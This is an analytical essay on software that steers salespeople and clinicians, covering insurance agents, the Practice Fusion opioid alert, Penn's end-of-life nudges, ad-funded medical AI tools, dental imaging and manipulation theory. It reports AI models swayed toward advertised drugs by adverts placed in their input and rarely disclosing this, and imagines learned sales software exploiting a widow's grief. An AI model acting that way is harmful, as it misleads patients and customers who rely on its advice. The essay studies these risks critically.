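The agents had little financial reason to recommend a bad plan. They earned an hourly wage plus a bonus, which was the same for every health plan but smaller if the customer bought only drug cover. But they and their customers gave premiums between six and seven times as much weight as expected medical bills.

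An invented example shows how much overweighting premiums can cost a customer. Plan A has a premium of $400 a year and expected bills of $1,500 for a particular customer. Plan B has a premium of $700 and expected bills of $600, so it is $600 cheaper in total. But if each dollar of premium counts six times as much as a dollar of bills, plan A has a weighted cost of 3,900 and plan B has one of 4,800, so plan A looks cheaper.

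By 2017, the marketplace had built a tool from the company Picwell into the agents' screens and required agents to use it. The agent enters the customer's age, sex, location and regular prescriptions, and asks which doctors they see. A model trained on the claims of about 1.2 million people predicts the customer's medical costs. The software then works out what the customer would pay under each plan, adjusts for the risk of a very expensive year, and gives each plan a score out of 100. Good matches appear in green and poor ones in red.

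With the tool, agents and customers gave premiums and expected bills almost equal weight. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the average choice was $278 better than it would have been if agents and customers had chosen as they did in 2015. Calls also got about 20% shorter.

The weakest agents improved the most. In 2015, customers of the worst fifth of agents lost about twice as much as customers of the best fifth, and the tool removed much of that gap. Lower-quality agents gave better recommendations with the tool than the top agents had given without it.

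Agents considered more than the scores. The scores didn't account for the number of doctors and hospitals in each plan's network, but agents gave this as much weight as before. They also kept enrolling some customers with Kaiser Permanente, an insurer that runs its own hospitals and clinics, when it cost a little more. Customers who would have lost a lot of money with Kaiser tended to enroll with other insurers.

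#### How far to trust the improvement

Gruber and colleagues all owned stakes in Picwell. The marketplace assigned customers to agents at random, but it didn't randomly choose which agents got the tool. The $278 estimate therefore comes from comparing two years, adjusted for the plans available. Agents also received training on the tool before the 2017 season. But the 2017 agents were less experienced on average, so experience doesn't explain the improvement.

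The researchers judged choices partly by expected medical costs, which came from the same sort of prediction that the agents saw. If the model underestimated someone's costs, the recommendation and the researchers' evaluation of it would both be wrong in the same direction.

They therefore also checked whether customers changed plans the following year. People in plans the software hadn't recommended were more than twice as likely to switch. To rule out that these people were just more restless, the researchers used the fact that customers were randomly assigned to agents. Those assigned an agent with better-scoring recommendations were also less likely to leave. Switching is a better sign of dissatisfaction here than cancellation was in China, because customers had a regular chance to change plans. But some may have switched because the same software advised it a year later.

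The estimated gain of $278 would also offset less than a quarter of the original $1,260 loss, assuming choices in 2017 would otherwise have been as bad as in 2015.

### Objective, pay and information

The Chinese and American tools both made agents more productive, but they had been set up to do different things.

| | Chinese agency | American marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| What the software predicts | Whether a person will buy | What each plan will cost the customer |
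| What it uses | The person's reading on WeChat | Age, sex, location and prescriptions |
| How agents earn | Commission, on average 24% of the premium before the experiment | Hourly pay and a bonus that is the same for every health plan |
| What happened to information the software left out | Agents paid less attention to health risks | Agents gave doctor networks as much weight as before |
| Evidence on customers | No detectable change in cancellations | Choices $278 better on average |

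The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference mattered. They do show that neutral pay isn't enough. The American agents had no commission to earn in 2015, yet their customers still lost $1,260 on average because nobody on the call could work out the likely bills. For the same reason, some bad advice would probably have continued in India even if commission had been abolished.

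A suitability tool is less certain to help customers whose agents work on commission. Such an agent could show customers the scores only when they favour the policy that pays a higher commission. The Indian agents' response to the disclosure rule suggests that some would. Gruber and colleagues point out that American insurance brokers often earn commissions that vary by insurer, and expect the advice in their study to be better than usual.

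The American tool also made agents learn about the customer, because they had to ask for the customer's details and enter them before they could get a recommendation. Agents received the Chinese scores without having to talk to the customer, so they could learn that someone was ready to buy before knowing anything about their health or savings. The quickest way to use that knowledge was to make the sale. An employer that wanted agents to have the scores and also learn about customers could hold back the high-intent tag until the agent had recorded the customer's needs, although this would lose some sales.

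Customers who already want a policy may need that protection more than most. The Indian agents went along with customers' mistaken preferences because it was the easiest way to sell. When software sends agents to people who are already eager to buy, the agents meet more customers whose mistakes they would rather not correct.

Adverse selection appeared in both countries, but for different reasons. In China, agents seem to have collected too little information about risk. In the United States, sicker customers became better at finding the generous plans that suited them. This helps those customers, at least until insurers raise the price of generous plans. A rise in claims therefore doesn't reliably show that software has harmed buyers.

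The evidence covers one tool that decides whom to approach and another that ranks products. Neither wrote the agent's words. A tool that also drafts the pitch could shift customers' choices further in either direction. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment with e-books, the pitch affected choices far more than the ranking did.

### A proposed rule for brokers and advisers

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, proposed a rule about conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. The rule would have applied whether the technology dealt with the investor directly or a human passed on its output. One of the SEC's examples was a broker who emails a client a recommendation generated by software.

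The firm would have had to check whether the software took account of the firm's interests or those of its staff and, if so, whether it put them ahead of the investor's. It would then have had to eliminate any such conflict or neutralise its effect. It would also have needed written policies and records. Telling investors about the conflict wouldn't have been enough.

A ranking formula that multiplies the chance of a sale by the firm's profit, like the one in Pega's training material, would have needed this check if a broker had used it to recommend funds. The firm could have removed profit from the formula or adjusted it so that profit didn't affect which fund came first.

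A score like the Chinese agency's would have been a harder case because it doesn't include profit, and the conflict arises later, through the agent's commission. The proposal also exempted conflicts that arose solely from a firm's attempt to open a new account, which is often the purpose of lead scoring.

The SEC's commissioners approved the proposal three to two. The two dissenters and much of the financial industry objected that its definition of technology was broad enough to include spreadsheets and simple formulas. They also argued that brokers and advisers already had duties to their clients, and that the SEC was abandoning its usual practice of letting investors consent to conflicts of interest once they know about them.

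The objection that the rule was too broad has some merit, because firms would have had to examine tools that rank products by suitability as well as those that rank them by profit. If the cost had led firms to drop useful tools, customers could have lost the kind of help that the American health insurance agents gave them. The case for relying on disclosure is weaker, given how the Indian agents reacted to it. But that disclosure rule covered only one type of policy and agents could easily avoid it, so a rule that covered every product might have worked better.

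The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act on the subject again. The withdrawal left in place Regulation Best Interest, which since 2020 has required brokers to act in ordinary investors' best interest when recommending an investment. Investment advisers have a separate duty to put their clients first. Neither duty covers a worker who sells phone contracts or ordinary term insurance.

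## What changes when the worker is a clinician?

A customer who calls a phone company expects the worker to try to sell something and can allow for that. Patients have less reason to be on guard with a doctor, who has a duty to put their health first. Someone who sells phone contracts should be honest but has no comparable duty to recommend the best contract, or to advise against buying one when that would be better for the customer. Most patients also can't check medical advice for themselves, so they rely on the doctor being independent of whoever profits from the treatment.

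A prompt that would sound like a sales pitch from a call-centre worker can therefore sound like a medical opinion from a doctor. But doctors also have years of training, professional rules and a licence to lose, which should make them better at rejecting bad prompts. An American criminal case suggests that this protection is weaker than expected.

### The alert that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion gave doctors its medical record software for free, and tens of thousands of clinicians used it. The company earned money partly by charging drug companies for clinical decision support alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, describes how the company sold one of these alerts to an opioid maker identified as "Pharma Co. X".

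The drug company made extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly over many hours. They are highly addictive, and the company's leading product was labeled only for severe pain that other treatments couldn't adequately control. By 2015 doctors were prescribing lower doses as the public became more aware of the dangers. Practice Fusion offered the company an alert based on its "brand objectives". Those objectives included reaching patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable.

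A Practice Fusion employee forecast that the alert would bring the drug company 2,777 extra patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue. Practice Fusion understood that selling alerts based on such returns was unlawful. The employee told colleagues to leave the figures out of the written proposal and explain them to the client in person. Another employee wrote that the goal was "to sell it as a study".

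Under the contract, which took effect in March 2016, the drug company agreed to pay $959,700 for the alert and a related analysis. The terms were that the project would follow national guidelines and wouldn't encourage use of the company's products.

#### How it worked

The finished system had three alerts.

1. The first encouraged clinicians to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. If a patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the second suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
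3. If a patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, the third told the clinician to create a follow-up plan and offered a menu of options.

The menu had nine entries in alphabetical order, including physical therapy, surgery and "Pain resolved". One was opioid therapy, with the short-acting and extended-release types in brackets but no brand name. A busy doctor could easily have taken the menu for a neutral checklist, especially since assessing pain and planning a follow-up are also part of a federal quality measure for clinicians.

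The drug company's marketing staff had asked for the extended-release option. A Practice Fusion sales executive, the only person at Practice Fusion to earn a commission on the deal, added it to the draft. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved it. Neither the executive nor the officer had experience treating pain with these drugs.

Two weeks after the contract took effect, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to prefer other treatments and, if they used opioids at all, to start with immediate-release ones at the lowest effective dose. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert but didn't follow it. The menu listed extended-release opioids even for patients whose pain wasn't severe and for those who had never taken an opioid.

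People wrote the fixed rules behind all of this, so the case is a precedent for AI steering but not an example of software that learned to steer. A model trained to raise prescriptions might have learned which doctors were most responsive and when to prompt them. It might also have left less evidence, because a model can pick up a tactic without anyone requesting it. In this case, prosecutors could quote emails in which people asked for particular changes.

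#### What the alert did

The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. By the end of November 2016, it had reached 97,000 clinicians during visits by 7.5 million patients.

According to the agreed facts, clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. Practice Fusion also told the drug company in December 2016 that prescriptions were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. Neither comparison was a controlled experiment, and doctors who treat a lot of pain would trigger more alerts and would prescribe more opioids even without them. Practice Fusion did accept that the alert had led to additional prescriptions of the drug company's opioids, but the agreed facts don't include the number, and the figure of 2,777 patients was a forecast.

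The December presentation also compared treatments. Only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment. These patients may have started with pain that was harder to treat, so the figure doesn't prove that the drugs worked less well, but it should have worried anyone whose goal was pain relief.

A lawyer for the drug company attended the presentation and considered pausing the programme, but it continued. The material Practice Fusion supplied for the lawyers' review didn't explain the commercial objective.

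Medical training doesn't seem to have protected patients much here, perhaps because the alert gave doctors so little to object to. It made them measure pain more often, prompted them for a plan and put the sponsor's type of drug on the list, but it contained no instruction to prescribe an opioid.

#### The settlement

Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Just over $26 million was for the criminal case. The rest settled civil claims, which also concerned thirteen other sponsored alerts and the software's official certification, so the total doesn't measure the harm from the opioid alert. The claims about the other alerts remain allegations. The government said that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the conditions that triggered them and,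 in some cases, drafted the wording.

The government agreed to defer prosecution on several conditions, including that an independent oversight organisation review and approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion introduced it. A reviewer who compared the opioid menu with the CDC guideline would probably have noticed the problem. However, the condition bound only Practice Fusion and covered only sponsored alerts, so it wouldn't apply to prompts that a hospital designs for its own doctors.

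### Text messages to cancer doctors

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, used prompts to get cancer doctors to talk to patients about dying. Most people with cancer die without a recorded discussion of what they want from treatment. One reason is that cancer doctors correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months.

*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of nudges, which make one choice more likely without removing the others. The nudges encouraged clinicians to have serious illness conversations, in which they follow a guide to ask patients what they understand about their illness and what matters most to them.

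Every Thursday, a machine-learning algorithm used medical records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Clinicians received an email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues'. It linked to a list of up to six of the highest-risk patients due the following week, all with a risk of at least 10%. On the morning of each of those visits, the clinician got a text message reminding them to consider a conversation, unless they had ticked a box to decline the reminder. People decided what to ask clinicians to do for the patients the algorithm selected.

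*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 20,506 patients over 40 weeks. Clinics started using the nudges at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare clinics that had them with clinics still waiting.

| Outcome | Without the nudges | With the nudges |
|---|---|---|
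| Visits by high-risk patients with a recorded conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Visits by other patients with a recorded conversation | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Chemotherapy or similar drug treatment in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolment in a hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The increase in conversations is well supported. It extended to patients the algorithm hadn't flagged, perhaps because clinicians got used to thinking about who might be close to death. Even so, more than 86% of high-risk patients' visits led to no recorded conversation. Clinicians clearly felt able to ignore the reminders, whether because it seemed like the wrong moment or they had no time.

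The evidence on treatment is weaker. The 10.4% figure comes from just 24 of 231 patients who died. Adjusting for differences between clinics and periods made the estimated reduction much larger than the raw one, so the estimate depends heavily on that adjustment. Among the high-risk patients who died, the share who received such treatment fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%. That drop could be due to chance, as could the differences in the other end-of-life outcomes.

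The trial also didn't measure patients' mood or quality of life. Less treatment near death can spare people suffering, but some patients want to try everything. In a later Penn trial, 1,166 high-risk patients answered a short questionnaire before their visits. About 88% wanted to know "all the details" from their care team, and 62% were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. A good conversation would bring out both wishes, but counting recorded conversations doesn't measure whether the doctor listened.

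#### More nudges, smaller gains

*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) reports that later trial, which tested whether further nudges would help. The trial included 4,450 high-risk patients, whose clinicians all already received the text messages. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to also receive weekly comparisons with colleagues, and some patients to receive the questionnaire.

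Within six months, 11.2% of patients had a recorded conversation when their clinicians got only the texts. Adding either the comparisons or the questionnaire raised the share to 11.5%, and adding both raised it to 14.1%. The combined effect was only just statistically significant. The researchers found no clear change in referrals to palliative care or in aggressive treatment near death.

This result doesn't count against the texts, since every group received them. It does suggest that a reminder on the right morning achieved most of what nudges could, and that comparing doctors with their colleagues added little. In the first trial, clinics waiting for the new nudges had already been getting weekly comparisons for about a year, but conversations there were rare. Abdulhalim and colleagues' study of support workers also gave employers little reason to expect much from peer comparison.

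#### The waiver of consent

Researchers normally need people's informed consent to include them in a trial. The university's ethics board waived this requirement for both trials because it considered the risk minimal. The researchers therefore didn't have to ask patients whether an algorithm could estimate their risk of death and prompt a doctor to raise the subject.

There is a good case for the waiver. National guidelines recommend having these conversations early, and the same guide had reduced patients' anxiety and depression in an earlier trial. The clinicians had also trained for the conversations and decided whether to go ahead with them. But the conversation that may follow a reminder is a bigger intervention than the reminder itself. About 35% of the high-risk patients in the first trial died before it ended, so the algorithm also directed doctors' attention to many people who outlived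 the study. Some of them may have found the subject alarming.

### What separates the two cases?

Practice Fusion and Penn Medicine both used medical records to select patients and prompted clinicians to act during visits. An outsider could check several differences between the two without knowing anyone's motives. Saying that Penn meant well isn't enough to distinguish them, because a doctor can't see intentions on a screen and Practice Fusion's contract also promised to follow guidelines.

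Practice Fusion's sponsor sold one of the treatments on the menu. Sponsorship doesn't always make an alert harmful, since a manufacturer could pay for reminders about a vaccine that patients ought to have. But it affects which alerts get built. Practice Fusion and the drug company first discussed using the software to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. They dropped that idea and built an alert to increase sales. A company that wants to sell more opioids has little reason to pay for software that identifies people who shouldn't take them.

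Health systems can have a financial interest too. Manz and colleagues call treatment in the last days of life low-value care and suggest that nudges could help practices whose pay depends on performance. If such a practice earned more when dying patients received less treatment, it could send the same text messages to save money.

Patients would have some protection if the messages prompted clinicians to talk with them rather than to choose a treatment. The Penn texts suggested a conversation, in which a patient could ask for more treatment as well as less. Practice Fusion's third alert prompted the doctor to choose from a list of treatments, which the doctor could do without finding out what the patient wanted. A text prompting oncologists to consider stopping chemotherapy would have been much closer to the opioid alert, even if it came from a hospital with no sponsor.

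Penn's researchers published their results, including the outcomes that didn't improve, while Practice Fusion tracked switches to extended-release opioids for its sponsor, and the programme continued despite disappointing figures on pain. Penn's objective was still imperfect, because clinicians who know that their conversations will appear in a weekly comparison have a reason to hold and record a hurried one. Takvorian and colleagues acknowledge that a record is a poor measure of a conversation's quality.

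### AI reference tools with drug advertising

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. About 65% of American doctors used it in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters, according to company figures in NBC News' *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. Few patients know about it. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* notes that the tool is free to clinicians and that drug advertising pays for part of it.

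A study of its use, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, analysed 270 million questions from 950,000 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Monthly users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About a third of the questions concerned treatment, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on a French-language blog about medical AI. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, where mistakes and bias are harder to spot.

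Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and *JAMA*'s publisher licenses content to the company. The study measured use, not the accuracy of the answers or the effect on patients. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of similar tools and found that they sometimes improved clinicians' decisions and sometimes didn't.

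Doctors decide when to consult the app OpenEvidence, so its answers alone aren't steering. One doctor told The New York Times that the app was now "a consultant, a thought partner". The app's adverts are closer to steering, because an outside company pays to influence the doctor and the adverts can appear just as the doctor is deciding what to prescribe.

#### Are the answers separate from the adverts?

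In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) promises an "impenetrable separation" between adverts and answers. It says that the two run on unconnected systems, that advertisers can't influence the answers, and that it marks adverts clearly. The policy also allows contextual adverts, which relate to what the user is reading, and "native" adverts, which resemble the content around them. OpenEvidence can change the policy at any time.

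Even a perfect separation between adverts and answers would protect only the answers. OpenEvidence shows adverts beside relevant content, and they bring in about $150 million a year, according to figures from The Information, a technology news outlet, in EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence doubles in value as AI heats up physicians' medical search*. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* points to a stricter norm in medical journals, where the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors considers it best practice not to sell adverts for a product to appear next to editorial content about it. EBSCO publishes medical reference material, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its article also cites an older one, which found that doctors widely believe their training sets them apart from other people in dealings with drug companies.

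In a *JAMA* opinion article, Singh and Mello argue that targeted adverts in these tools can influence clinicians, particularly when the adverts appear often and next to relevant questions. They call for clear labels, strict limits on targeting adverts by the question a doctor has just asked, and oversight by health systems and professional bodies. They also acknowledge the argument that advertising gives access to clinicians whose employers don't pay for a subscription. A rural doctor with a free tool that shows adverts may well treat patients better than one with no tool.

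*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment that shows what could happen if the separation failed. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 general-purpose AI models 33 clinical cases written by doctors. In some runs, they placed a clearly labelled drug advert just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advert and 35% without it. In four cases, adding the advert took a model from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

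The effect varied by company, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), from the same French-language blog. It exceeded 20 percentage points for all three of Google's Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's. Anthropic's three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. These were February 2026 versions, and newer models may behave differently.

The adverts mostly shifted the models' choices among medically acceptable drugs. They didn't clearly lead the models to recommend unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. This limits the danger but makes the influence hard to detect, since a doctor who checked the recommendation against a guideline would find nothing wrong. The patient might still pay more or get a drug with side effects that matter to them. In a sample of written answers, only 29.9% mentioned the advert.

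Omar and colleagues didn't test whether doctors prescribed differently as a result, and their experiment didn't involve OpenEvidence's system. A model can also favour one company without any advertising. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that AI models recommend, warns that a model that favours a manufacturer, for whatever reason, can become its "unwitting sales representative".

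### X-rays that help to sell fillings

Dental software can now mark suspected decay on an X-ray in colour. Vendors market it partly as a way to raise treatment acceptance, the share of recommended treatments that patients agree to. The dentist still makes the recommendation, but the patient sees the software's evidence for it on a screen.

Patients seem to understand these images better. In *Patients' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry*, a controlled study, people recognised decay more often when AI had coloured it in than when an arrow pointed to it. The AI images didn't significantly change how much they trusted the dentist's diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence-produced radiographic enhancements in dental clinical care* suggests that such images may motivate people to seek treatment earlier. That is plausible, but patients who recognise decay in a picture may still decline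 a filling, and neither result confirms the vendors' claims about treatment acceptance.

Higher acceptance would help patients only if they needed the treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Integrated with Intraoral Digital Imaging in Dental Caries Detection*, a research review, describes a study by Devlin and colleagues of decay confined to the enamel, the tooth's outer layer. Dentists detected 75.8% of this decay with AI, compared with 44.3% without it, but the share of sound teeth they correctly identified as sound fell from 96.3% to 85.4%.

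Suppose dentists examine 1,000 places on patients' teeth, and 100 of them have early decay. At those rates, they would get the following results.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Places with decay that dentists find | 44 | 76 |
| Sound places that dentists mistake for decay | 33 | 131 |
| Share of all the places they mark that are sound | 43% | 63% |

The dentists would find 32 more places with real decay and raise 98 more false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if the dentist applies fluoride and checks the tooth again later, which is often the right treatment for decay this early, but it does more harm if the dentist drills. A coloured patch looks just as convincing to the patient when there is no decay under it, and a dentist paid per filling has a financial reason not to question it. An employer that sets treatment acceptance as the objective would count an unnecessary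 filling as a success.

### Note-taking software that listens to the visit

AI note-taking tools, often called AI scribes, listen to a medical visit and draft the doctor's notes, which can save the doctor a lot of typing. This also gives the software a live transcript of the conversation, the same input that a call-centre coaching system uses.

OpenEvidence launched a free scribe called Visits in August 2025. In *OpenEvidence vs Doximity*, the investment research firm Sacra interprets free features like this as a way to keep doctors using the app and so support its advertising sales. That interpretation doesn't show that adverts influence the notes. Researchers don't yet seem to have measured how live prompts from scribes affect what doctors prescribe.

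Such prompts could be useful, for example by reminding a doctor to ask about allergies before prescribing an antibiotic. If a drug company paid for them, they would resemble Practice Fusion's alerts, but they could respond to everything the patient said instead of to a pain score.

An AI scribe's prompts would also be harder to review. Practice Fusion's overseer could read a sponsored alert before any doctor saw it, but a scribe might write a new prompt for every patient. A reviewer would need to run the software on many test visits, with and without the sponsor's material, and compare the prompts. Omar and colleagues recommend that developers and health systems make this kind of comparison for AI tools that receive promotional content.

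## Can a customer be manipulated if nobody in the chain intends it?

Practice Fusion's emails showed prosecutors what the company and its sponsor wanted from the opioid alert. A steered sales call may leave no such record, because nobody may have wanted anything worse than a sale. A worker says something true in a friendly voice, the customer buys something they don't need, and the company can defend itself like this:

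1. Manipulating someone requires an intention to manipulate them.
2. The worker sincerely believed the line.
3. The software has no intentions.
4. The employer only asked for more sales.
5. So nobody manipulated the customer.

The argument leaves out the vendor, but the vendor could say much the same as the employer. Anyone who thinks the customer was manipulated has to reject at least one of the first four statements.

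Three invented calls to a phone company help to test them.

- **The scarcity warning.** A customer says he wants to think about buying a handset. The software prompts the worker to say that only 12 are left at this price. That is true and has been all day, but the software shows the prompt only when a customer hesitates.
- **The empathy cue.** A customer's voice shakes as she explains that her husband has died and the account needs a new name. The software tells the worker to show empathy. Half a minute later, it prompts an offer of handset insurance at £12 a month, which she doesn't need. The worker feels sorry for her and sounds it.
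- **The cheaper plan.** A customer pays £40 a month and uses little data. The software prompts the worker to mention a £25 plan that covers everything he uses. It does so because customers who find out that they are overpaying often leave.

Nobody at the company wrote an instruction to exploit hesitation or grief. The software learned from past calls which prompts worked and when.

### Does manipulation require an intention?

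Many theories of manipulation mention intention, but *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) describes a disagreement among philosophers about what the manipulator has to intend. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, whose extravagant gifts make relatives feel guilty for paying her too little attention. Manne thinks Joan can be manipulating them without consciously meaning to.

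Someone who insists that manipulation requires conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates anyone. They may then have to deny it of small children too, who often seem manipulative before they can form complicated intentions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps those that sell more. It could settle on a design that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen it. One could say that manipulation requires no intention, or that it requires intention and the algorithm therefore can't manipulate. Many people will dislike both answers. Some philosophers say that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that an algorithm is manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent manipulative results.

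Financial regulators have also had to decide whether manipulation requires intent. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that the United States requires intent for conduct to count as market manipulation, while the United Kingdom does not.

The first premise is therefore true only on a strict definition of manipulation. A weaker version, that somebody must have been trying to influence the customer, is more plausible. But it doesn't help the company, because the company bought the software to influence customers.

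### What the worker, the software and the employer intend

The worker who mentions the 12 handsets correctly believes the number. But the worker doesn't know why the prompt appeared for this customer and not the last one, so believing the number doesn't mean they can vouch for the prompt's timing.

A messenger's honesty also reveals little about whoever is behind the message. In a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to hospital and sincerely reports that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. If she had believed the officer, the man would have tricked her through an honest messenger. A prompted worker is in the officer's position, except that nobody behind the worker has to be pretending.

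Whether the software has intentions depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues propose one that doesn't require the system to have a mind. Under their definition, a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. They also describe a stricter test that one of them, Henry Ashton, based on criminal law. Under that test, an AI system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

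Software that ranks prompts by the predicted chance of a sale comes close to meeting these conditions. It can choose among prompts, it receives the sales records, it predicts the effect of each prompt, and a sale raises its score. A fixed rule that mentions stock levels whenever a customer hesitates predicts nothing, so it has no such intention, even if it produces the same sentence.

Intending to make a sale is still different from intending to use a widow's grief to make it. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. An auditor could retrain the phone company's software on simulated calls in which distress made no difference to sales. If the retrained software no longer offered insurance straight after signs of distress, that would be good evidence that it had been using the distress to sell.

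That leaves the employer. In response to the objection that AI lacks intent, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points to the designer's intention or to whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law. It concedes that intention becomes more complicated when a deep learning system acts independently of its designer. Foreseeability is easier to apply to the phone company than intention. An employer that rewards software for sales and never checks how it gets them is reckless in Baron's sense. An employer has a better defence if it tests the software's prompts and removes those that follow signs of distress, even if it misses a few.

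### Manipulation as hidden influence

The company's defence also depends on the definition of manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In a fuller version that Carroll and colleagues quote, the influence must also be intentional and exploit weaknesses in how the person makes decisions.

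None of the three customers knows about the software, so something is hidden in every call. A similar idea from Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the three calls better. He holds that changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events is manipulation if the chain works only because the person is unaware of it.

One can apply this by imagining that the worker explains the prompt to the customer. "Our software suggested this plan because people like you tend to leave" wouldn't put off a customer who is about to save £180 a year. "Our software detected that you were upset and suggested insurance" would probably end the call with the widow. The handset buyer is harder to predict. He might discount the warning if he learned that the company gives it only to people who hesitate, even though it's true that only 12 handsets are left.

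If manipulation requires an intention to hide, the company can deny manipulating customers because it never decided to conceal the prompts from them. The customers are on the phone, so they can't see the prompts anyway.

*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) raises a different objection to the hidden-influence view. If manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it, so whether it happened depends on how alert the victim was. Klenk's example is Zaire, an expert in online advertising who doesn't plan to have children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but she still begins to doubt her decision.

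Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that Zaire is free to weigh the adverts like any other pressure she knows about. That reply is less convincing for a grieving customer on a live call, who has only a few seconds to respond to someone being kind to her.

### Manipulation as leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting a person's psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, the beliefs a person attends to are true and relevant, their desires match what they think they have reason to do, and their emotions suit the situation and draw attention to what matters. Manipulating someone means trying to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals.

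This explains how someone can manipulate another person with a true statement. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack is arguing with his partner Jill about whose family to visit for the holidays. He reminds her that she may lose her job, to make her anxious and easier to bully. The reminder is true but has nothing to do with the holidays.

Noggle judges whether an attempt to influence someone is manipulative by what the influencer thinks is ideal for that person. The scarcity warning is therefore not manipulative if the worker thinks a customer choosing a handset ought to know about the stock. Noggle applies the same reasoning to sincere advertisers, while questioning whether any exist. Sincere people can still do wrong in other ways. In Noggle's view, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone but may be worse than someone who only pretends to be racist.

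One reason for this standard is that people should be able to tell whether they are breaking a moral rule. They can examine their own intentions but can't always know what is true or relevant. This reasoning works when one person chooses what to say and says it. But on a steered call, the worker can examine their intentions and find nothing wrong, because they didn't choose the sentence or its timing.

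Other philosophers judge manipulation by whether the resulting belief or emotion is actually faulty. On this view, the handset buyer is manipulated if the warning makes him feel more urgency than the stock justifies, and the widow is manipulated if the worker's sympathy makes the insurance seem a better buy than it is. The worker's sincerity doesn't matter in either case.

### Manipulation as careless influence

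On Klenk's own account, a manipulator must aim to influence someone but need not wish to mislead them. Someone acts manipulatively if they use a method to try to get another person to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons that person has to do so. A typical manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons.

This fits software that learns from sales. Suppose the phone company tries several prompts and keeps whichever sells best. The company would have kept the insurance offer whether or not the offer gave customers a reason to want insurance, so the offer is manipulative.

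A prompt to mention the cheaper plan can fail the test too. If the company chose that prompt only because it keeps customers, it would also have used an equally effective prompt that told them nothing useful. This customer was lucky that the most effective sentence also gave them a good reason.

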